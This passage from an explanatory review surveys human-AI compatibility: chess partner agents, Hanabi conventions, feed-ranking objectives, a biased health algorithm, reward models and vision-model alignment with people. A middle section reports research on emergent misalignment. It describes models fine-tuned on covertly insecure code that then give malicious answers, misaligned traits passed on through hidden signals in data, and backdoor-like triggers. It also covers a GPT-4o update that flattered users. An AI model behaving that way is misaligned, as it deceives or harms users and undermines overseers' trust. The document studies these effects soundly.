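A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the expector differs from Leela. Suppose move A gives an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner plays the team's next move, but 40% if the weak one does. For move B, the chances are 70% and 66%. Leela chooses A because it evaluates moves as if strong play will follow. The expector chooses B because its average chance of winning is 68%, compared with 60% for A.

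Hamade and colleagues scored each team by its win-share, the percentage of games it won, counting a draw as half a win. A team with 500 wins and 100 draws in 1,000 games has a win-share of 55%, and evenly matched teams have 50% each.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
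| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia, for comparison | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The ranges appear because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places.)

All three agents beat Leela as partners but lost heavily to it when playing alone. The tree agent had the best result in hand and brain but scored under 1% in ordinary chess. The last row shows that being weak or similar is not enough to make a good partner. Maia's closest possible match is another copy of Maia, and that pair lost badly.

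To see where the gains came from, the researchers measured how many percentage points of winning chance each move lost. In the tag team, the expector lost 1.37 points per move and Leela lost 1.16. But the expector's weak partner, a copy of Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, while the copy paired with Leela lost 4.21. Compared with Leela, the expector lost 0.21 points more per move, but its partner lost 0.84 points less.

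Part of that difference came from the traps the expector set for the weak player on the other side, rather than from helping its partner. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57%. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choices made its own partner's moves slightly worse, and it won by drawing larger errors from its opponents. The win-share therefore combines fit with a partner and skill at exploiting an opponent. A physician who takes over from an AI system needs only the fit, so the 57% is probably a better guide than the 66.5% to what such training could do for her.

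The agents had become compatible with a style of play as well as a level of skill, so they were also less successful with partners they had not been designed for. When the weak partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to about the strength of the 1100-rated Maia, the expector and attuned agents designed for Maia scored 44% each. When the partner was one of 23 models of individual Lichess players, an expector designed for the general Maia at the nearest rating still won, but its median score was only 53.3%.

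None of the weak partners in these experiments was a person. Maia was a reasonable substitute because it imitates people, but it learned from ordinary games, and team games can lead to positions that ordinary games rarely reach. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked whether Maia remains human-like when it shares a side with Leela, and found that it kept most of the human biases examined. However, people tend to overlook backward moves, and Maia was no more likely than Leela to overlook them.

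### Tests with people

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closely related to the expector's on people. The system learned from human games how likely a player of a given rating is to win from any position. It recommends the move that gives that player the best chance of winning if she plays on alone, whereas Stockfish recommends the move that would be best if perfect play followed.

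Twenty players from local chess clubs played 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by Stockfish, a move chosen by the new system, or a move that a person would typically make. The player then finished the game against a program that imitates people. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the new system's moves than after either of the others, and in the weakest group its lead over Stockfish was more than 35 percentage points. Among the strongest players, Stockfish's moves worked as well as the new system's.

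These effects would be smaller in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions where they expected the new system to have an advantage of at least 20 points. In simulations from random positions, one move from the new system improved results by a little over two percentage points more than Stockfish's move did for players rated 800, and by about 0.3 points more for players rated 2400. The players in the experiment also started from the position after the move, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have taken the advice.

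The simulations also indicate when adapting to the user helps. For players rated 800, the new system was better than Stockfish even when it replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it was better only when it replaced up to about one move in twenty. As the machine makes more of the moves, the player's weaknesses affect the game less, so it becomes better to assume perfect play.

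In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), 21 club players played hand and brain with a machine partner. The partner was always Maia at a rating of 1500, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better with an agent like Hamade's.

### Conventions that people do not share

In cooperative games, programs that train with copies of themselves can become excellent partners for each other but poor partners for people. This training, called self-play, rewards any habit that works with the copy, however arbitrary. In the video game Overcooked, players prepare meals together in a shared kitchen. As a hypothetical example, two copies might always walk clockwise around the counter, so a person who went the other way would keep bumping into her partner. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that agents trained by self-play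 fail with human partners in Overcooked.

The card game Hanabi depends even more on shared habits. Players build stacks of cards in order, and each can see her partner's cards but not her own. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in her partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so experienced players read more into them than their literal meaning. A hint about a single card, for example, may mean "play this now". Programs trained by self-play develop similar codes, but these often fail with a partner trained separately.

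*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduces a measure of how much meaning passes between partners in this way. It takes the probability that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and subtracts the actual failure rate. In one example, the hints mean a card could be any of eight equally likely copies, three of which would fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If such plays fail only 30% of the time, the gap is 32.5 percentage points, and the partner's choices must have conveyed more than the literal hints.

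The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people. These players came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual players. In simulated games between programs that follow hand-written rules, the gap was close to zero, mostly because those programs played cards that were already certain to fit.

The most relevant results come from games in which people played with one of three programs. Two of the programs chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and the third, Outer, gave informative hints without aiming at any particular action. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards with a literal failure chance of 38% to 41%, but 34.4% of those plays failed with Outer, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two. People seem to look for an intention behind a hint even when there isn't one, and more of their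 plays then fail. Two participants supplied over half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held when the researchers compared the same people across programs.

Programs that score equally well aren't always equally good partners. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues in which people preferred a rule-based Hanabi partner to one trained by reinforcement learning, although the two scored similarly. Changing the training method can help. Agents trained by Other-Play, a method designed to prevent private codes, scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

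Training a general model on human text may not be enough to make it fit well with human partners. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs took turns describing abstract figures to each other for 50 rounds. Each pair was two people, two copies of the language model GPT-5, or one of each. In such games, people replace long descriptions with short names that both understand. According to the paper's full title, people and language models both learn to form conventions, "just not with each other". GPT-5 had learned from an enormous number of human conventions, but forming a new one with a partner is a different skill. Newer models may be better at it.

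### Learning an unfamiliar style

People can also adapt to a program by learning from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seem to go beyond what human players know. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving them. AlphaZero had learned without any human games, yet people can learn at least some of its unfamiliar ideas.

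This is encouraging for systems that people have good reason to keep unlike themselves, since a system that only imitated grandmasters would have had less to teach them. But four people are a small sample, and getting better at selected positions doesn't show that they could predict AlphaZero or take over from it in the middle of a game. Top grandmasters also already know a great deal about chess, which helps them understand new ideas. Narayanan and colleagues' weaker players did worse when left to continue from Stockfish's best move. They may need a partner that adapts to them long before they can learn to follow one that doesn't.

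## How designers' choices decide what a system values

Most tasks have no agreed measure of success. Chess is an exception because players agree that the goal is to win, so a designer who trains a program for another goal knows what she is giving up. The designers of a social media feed have to decide what makes one post better than another. They do this by choosing what the system predicts, whose data it learns from, which objective it maximises, which options it may consider and how users can correct it, though few of these choices look like moral decisions to them.

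Suppose a feed has room for one of three posts. For each post, the system has the probability that a user will click on it and users' rating, from 1 to 5, of how much they value seeing it. The post's score is the click probability plus w times the rating, where w is a weight that the designers choose.

| Post | Chance of a click | Rating | Score if w = 0.02 | Score if w = 0.07 | Score if w = 0.20 |
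|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | **0.34** | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 4 | 0.28 | **0.48** | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | **1.10** |

Post A ranks first when the weight w is below 0.05, B when w is between 0.05 and 0.10, and C when w is above 0.10. A weight of 0.05 means that one extra point of rating is worth five extra clicks per hundred views. More data would improve the estimates of clicks and ratings, but the designers would still have to decide how many clicks a point of rating should be worth.

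The rate can also change by accident. If an engineer converts the ratings to percentages (40, 80 and 100) and leaves w at 0.02, ratings count twenty times as much as before and the feed switches from A to C.

### What the system predicts, and from whose data

Designers often settle the most important trade-off when they choose what a system will predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the best-known case in 2019. US health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and did not use race as an input.

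The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so an accurate prediction of their costs understated their needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

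The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring group when a model predicted costs and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have missed the problem, because it would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The choice of target is partly about values, since a health system that ran the programme purely to save money might defend using cost. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers to check whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

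*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the detailed evidence comes from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, and a target that combined health with cost reduced the disparity by 84%.

The choice of whose behaviour to record also matters. In the feed example, suppose heavy users click on post A 40% of the time and light users never do. Heavy users are half of the people but produce three quarters of the records, which gives the estimate of 0.30. Counting each person once would give 0.20, the same as for B. If the other estimates stayed the same, A would then rank below B at any positive weight. Both averages are valid, the first per visit and the second per person.

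### Clicks against stated preferences

Many platforms have in effect set w close to zero, because they have far more clicks than ratings. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each of 806 US users, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged all the posts in random order, without knowing which list they came from.

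Posts in the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely posts typically vary) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users valued the ranking's posts slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political posts less (by 0.18). Earlier experiments at Twitter found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at usage would conclude that people liked the political posts it chose for them.

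Milli and colleagues then simulated a different objective by keeping the ten posts each user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because posts from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, it fell sharply, and users didn't see more posts from their own side. Asking people what they want is therefore better than counting clicks in some respects, but designers still have to decide what to do when users want one-sided politics. This result is limited because the pool of posts was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking.

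Later field tests altered people's real feeds. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported on a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down in some users' feeds and up in others'. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of feed ranking on such feelings over periods of up to three months.

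In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that X users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions over seven weeks. Those who switched the other way didn't move back, apparently because they kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. A feed's ranking can therefore change the choices that designers later treat as evidence of what users want.

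### Options, constraints and corrections

A filter on the options can override the objective, as in Holtman's advert system. If the feed excludes any post rated below 3, B wins even when w is zero. Holtman compares such a filter to a company's compliance officers, who can block a plan however profitable it is. He suggests building it as an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by hand. He thinks people overlook this approach because translating laws into such rules is unglamorous work.

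Designers still decide what the rules cover, and a feed can show A without breaking any law. Holtman argues that if a company's business model conflicts with people's needs, its AI will hardly be better aligned than the company, so people may need to direct their demands at the business model or the regulator. Leaving an option out of a system can also matter as much as forbidding it. For example, a feed that must always supply another post can't help a user who would rather go to bed.

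Users' corrections can make up for earlier design choices only if the system registers them and designers give them enough weight. Milli and colleagues note that real platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether from surveys or from a "do not recommend" button. Doctors in the hospital programme could consider patients whom the algorithm had not selected automatically, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this undid only a small part of the disparity, far less than a better target did.

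### Objectives that leave something out

No designer can list everything people care about, so most objectives are incomplete. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a system whose objective includes only some of them. They derived conditions under which a system that keeps optimising any such objective eventually makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

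In an invented example, a feed can divide 16 units of effort between entertaining its user (e) and informing her (i), and her benefit is √e + √i. It starts with e = 4 and i = 9, leaving three units unused, so her benefit is 2 + 3 = 5. The feed's objective counts only entertainment, so it first puts the unused units there, and her benefit rises to √7 + √9, or about 5.6. It then moves effort from information to entertainment until e = 16 and i = 0, and her benefit falls to 4. A trial that ended after the first stage would have looked successful, because her benefit had only risen by then.

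The damage occurs only if the attributes compete. If the feed could become more entertaining without becoming less informative, the omission would be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that outcomes can improve if the objective accounts for the whole state of the world, for example by penalising changes to things it doesn't otherwise mention, or if the person can keep revising the objective.

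Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the system treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. The method assumes that she wrote an objective that leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. For each of many possible true objectives, the system estimates how likely she would have been to write the objective she did. The written objective provides little evidence about anything that was absent from those situations.

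In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target by sensible routes across grass and dirt, but forgets that the world may contain lava. Suppose the short route loses 3 points and crosses one square of lava, while the long route loses 5 and avoids it. A robot that takes the reward literally scores lava as 0 and chooses the short route. A robot using inverse reward design accounts for the fact that the designer would have written the same objective whether lava was worth −10, 0 or +10 to her. If it averages these values, it still gets 0 and crosses the lava. To avoid the lava, it must also be cautious. If it judges each route by its worst case, the short route scores −13 and the long one −5, so it takes the long route.

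The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar surface that was safe. Inverse reward design also can't help when the designer saw the relevant situation and made a bad choice, as with the health algorithm, whose makers knew they were predicting costs.

### Ratings and written rules in general models

Designers of general language models make many of these choices through other people's judgments. *Desired behaviors* recounts how Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI observed in 2022 that predicting the next fragment of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy, which became standard, has three steps. First, people write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher.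 Finally, the language model learns by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well.

The reward model usually relies on a simple formula:

chance that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the formula fits best when the blunt answer scores about 0.4 higher. A model that only maximises the score will then be blunt with everyone, which is a poor fit for the 40% who prefer a gentle answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, so disagreements like this were common.

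The weight designers give each reward signal also affects what a system values. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

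Developers also write down how a model should settle trade-offs. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and further training uses a model's judgments of which answers follow them best. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness and gives reasons for much of its guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. Because the ranking is public, a patient who uses a hospital's chatbot can find out that her instructions come third.

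Written specifications let people dispute a trade-off openly, which is hard to do with a weight inside a reward model. But general principles leave many cases undecided. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading language models a large set of requests in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The researchers found over 70,000 cases where the models' responses diverged substantially, and these often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the specifications.

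### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a general model for one task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, but it also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, a language model judge classed 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%.

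The eight questions make the effect look more common than it was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers selected these questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues used three controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no similar behaviour. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly malicious. The researchers inferred that the original models had generalised the apparent intent behind the code, since only their training set showed an assistant secretly harming its user.

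The effect also occurs with data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The harmful influence can be invisible to someone checking the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took lists of numbers generated by a misaligned model and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a new model trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned.

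How often it happens is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the insecure code, with two runs each. Only two models, both very large, became broadly misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. They scored each model's rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a rise from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The most affected model had also lost general ability, which may explain part of its score, and the least affected has an unusual design, so the fine-tuning may barely have changed it. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, which is a weakness because Schreiber and Goldstein's results varied so much between runs.

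Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. For instance, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but increased discriminatory answers.

### Competing explanations and uncertain fixes

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this view, bad advice is the kind of text a villain would write, so fine-tuning on it strengthens a villainous persona the model had already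 learned from earlier training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that ordinary generalisation explains more. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training data in the model's representation. The closer the prompt, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged scores over groups of prompts and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. But rewriting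 advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

Li and colleagues found no consistent link with distance when they simply instructed models to act evil. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning activates one evil persona in every context, but it is compatible with a weaker version in which fine-tuning strengthens villainous features mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Distance would then predict where the behaviour appears, and the features would help explain why it is malicious rather than incompetent.

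Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise the length of training. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided any measurable sign of it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Based on one model, Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work. Even where it worked, it may not have removed the problem, because one early-stopped model behaved much like its fully trained version when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts.

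*Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), gives a broader reason to be cautious about fixes. GPT-4o trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in code. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring the behaviour back with coding cues after training on 10,000. They also found it in GPT-4.1 models trained on the "educational" control data when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. So an insurer that tests its fine-tuned claims model with general questions could miss a problem that appears only when a question is formatted like a claim.

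## Whether a system shares people's concepts and mistakes

One might expect a general model trained on human data to group things as people do and to fail where people fail. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in vision, where people and models can judge the same pictures. Shared concepts and shared mistakes could both matter to a user. If she asks a program to sort her photographs and gives it one picture of a lizard labelled "animals", the program needs something like her concept of an animal to choose the right pictures. She can also check its work faster if she can guess which pictures it will get wrong.

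### Comparing concepts

Suppose a vision model gives each picture two numbers, one for how much it looks like an animal and one for how green and finely textured it is. A lizard gets (0.8, 1), a fern (0, 1) and a dog (1, 0). The lizard is a distance of 0.8 from the fern and about 1.02 from the dog, so the model treats it as more like the fern. Most people would put the lizard with the dog, because both are animals.

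To compare a model with people, researchers build two similarity matrices, which are tables of how similar each item is to every other item. They make one from the model's codes and the other from people's judgments, then calculate how strongly the two correlate. This method, called representational similarity analysis, is useful because researchers can't read a person's codes directly, and can't compare even two models' codes number by number. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training the same model twice on the same data produces different codes, because each run starts from random values, but the codes relate to one another in the same way.

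With three items there are only three pairs to compare:

| Pair | Model's rank (1 = most similar) | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 1 | 2 |
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 1 |
| Fern and dog | 3 | 3 |

A common choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

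Here n is the number of pairs. The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Ranks are useful because a person's rating of "seven out of ten" and a distance between two codes use different scales. Real studies use far more items. A set of 1,854 objects has over 1.7 million pairs.

Rating a million pairs is impractical, so researchers often use the odd-one-out test. They show people three items and ask which one fits least, which is the same as asking which two are most alike. In the example, the model would choose the dog and the person would choose the fern. They disagree on this test even though their matrices have a correlation of 0.5, because the correlation also counts their agreement on which pair is least alike. The usual score is the percentage of triplets on which the model and people choose the same item, and random guessing gets about 33%.

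The test also works on models whose developers keep the internal codes secret, since the model only has to answer the question. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million of these judgments from people and from two early general models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The researchers inferred which features best explained each set of answers. The models' features included recognisable ones such as "animal-related", and their overall structure aligned strongly with the one derived from people's answers.

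### How well people agree with one another

A model that agrees with people 60% of the time may be doing badly or almost as well as possible, depending on how often people agree with one another. Researchers call that level of agreement the noise ceiling. One way to calculate it is to compare each person's answer with the majority answer among the others. Suppose four of five people choose the fern and one chooses the dog. The first four each agree with the majority of the others and the fifth doesn't, so the ceiling for this triplet is 80%.

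A model can score above the ceiling. If the model chooses the fern, it agrees with the majority and scores 100% on a triplet where people averaged 80%. The higher score means the model is good at predicting the typical answer, not that it is more human than people are. People score lower because they have quirks and sometimes press the wrong button.

The ceiling also depends on what is being compared. THINGS is a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects that researchers often use for odd-one-out tests. One study in this section reports a ceiling of about 67% for these tests, and another reports 86%. The higher figure measures how reliably the most common answer comes up again when researchers repeat the test, and that answer varies less than one person's. A score of 60% is therefore close to the first ceiling but far below the second.

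### Teaching vision models human categories

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report a real case like the lizard example in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. A standard image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They argue that vision models generally capture fine distinctions better than broad ones. A model may represent two breeds of dog as similar but fail to group dogs with fish, which look very different but are also animals.

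The training objective does little to teach a classifier broad groups such as animals and plants. The classifier has to tell about a thousand categories apart, and it usually gets the same penalty for labeling a lizard a dog as for labeling it a cabbage, though a person would find the second mistake much stranger.

The researchers developed a method called AligNet to teach models the broad groups. They started with a large model that had learned from pictures and their captions, and adjusted its codes so that they predicted people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. The adjustment can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in a code. In the lizard example, halving the texture number would be enough. The lizard would then be about 0.54 from the dog and still 0.8 from the fern, so the model would choose the fern as the odd one out.

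The adjusted model matched 61.7% of people's choices on THINGS, where the ceiling was 66.7%. The researchers then used it to judge a very large number of new triplets of ordinary photographs, and fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce its judgments and its confidence in each one. This produces a lot of training data from a limited number of human answers, but the other models also learn the first model's mistakes.

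To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people, in a dataset called Levels. It has three kinds of triplet:

| What the triplets test | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

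Fine-tuning improved the models most on the broad categories. Before fine-tuning, the worst model did barely better than guessing on them. Afterwards, every model agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. The models were already good at finding the boundaries between categories, which is close to what many of them had been trained to do.

The fine-tuned models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated people's uncertainty from how long they took to answer, and each model's from how evenly its similarities were spread across the three pairs in a triplet. On broad categories, the correlation between the two was about 0 to 0.18 for the original models and about 0.5 for the fine-tuned ones. This could help a user as much as the better answers do, because a system that is uncertain about the cases she finds hard gives her a reason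 to look at them again.

General models did not automatically have this advantage. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are general models that accept both text and images, and they had already learned from a great deal of human text. On Levels, they did about as well as the better vision models did before fine-tuning, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the fine-tuned models. Newer general models may do better.

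Learning human categories also made the vision models more useful. Fine-tuning improved their learning of new categories from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The models also performed better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as different kinds of animal within the same broad category. On a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

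For the user with the photographs, one lizard is a reasonable example of "animals" if her program's code for a lizard is close to its codes for other animals. If the lizard's code is close to its codes for ferns, the program may put photographs of houseplants in her folder.

### When less similarity also helps

Models that are more similar to people don't always learn better. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, then measured how well each model's representations supported few-shot learning, which here meant learning new categories from 1 to 80 pictures each. The models most similar to people did best, but the least similar models did better than those in the middle.

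They found the same U-shape when they tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of picture. On black-and-white sketches, the five models most similar to people were right 48% of the time, the five closest to the average 27%, and the five least similar 38%. (These figures use one of three measures of similarity. The other two gave smaller differences in the same order.)

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this pattern from information theory. Imagine a teacher who describes a new animal to a student only by comparing it with things they both know: "a newt is more like a lizard than like a dog". If the student sees similarities differently, some of these comparisons will be false from his point of view. Let e be the share that are false for him. The amount of useful information in each comparison, measured in bits, is then:

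information = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the teacher and student always agree, each comparison gives the student one bit of information. If e, the rate at which they disagree, is 0.1, each comparison gives him about 0.53 bits, so he needs nearly twice as many to learn the same thing. If e is 0.5, he learns nothing, because each comparison is as likely to be false for him as true. If e is 0.9, he gets about 0.53 bits again, because once he knows that the teacher's comparisons are nearly always wrong for him, he can reverse them.

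The experiment supports the U-shape better than it supports this explanation. In the theory, the worst point is where model and people agree on half of all comparisons, but the researchers centred the U on the average model, which may not be at that point. They also mention that every model in the BEiT family had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples. The left side of the U may therefore be partly due to something else unusual about that family.

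Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They suggest that designers who can't collect enough human data to make a model very similar to people may do better not to try, since a partial improvement could leave it only moderately similar. They also found that distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, seemed to increase similarity to people and improve few-shot learning. AligNet's models learned by imitating a strong teacher, so the human judgments may not account for all of their gains.

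The benefit also depends on the task. A system's similarity to people, measured on photographs of everyday things, predicted few-shot learning less well for greyscale pictures of clothing, and even less well for handwritten digits. For problems such as protein folding, human concepts may not help at all, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths recommend matching the laws of physics instead.

How closely a model agrees with people about which things are similar matters more for its users than for its benchmark scores. A model that rates similarity in nearly the opposite way from a user might still learn her categories quickly from labelled examples. But when it makes a mistake, she will probably find it harder to see why, or to know which example to give it next.

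### Comparing mistakes

Two systems can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures how much people and vision models succeed and fail on the same items. Two of them agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate observers agree most of the time whatever their errors are. If both are right on 95% of items, they must agree on at least 90% even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency therefore subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

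expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 items and a model on 90. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Kappa then depends on where the model's ten errors fall:

| Model's errors on items the person also missed | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
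|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

Kappa is zero when the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, positive when they overlap more, and negative when they overlap less.

The highest possible kappa in this example is 0.62 rather than 1, because the model makes fewer errors than the person. This limit matters more as models improve. If the model were right on 98 items, its kappa could not be higher than about 0.15, even if the person had also missed both of the items it got wrong. So a low kappa can mean that a model's mistakes differ from the person's, or that the model makes few mistakes.

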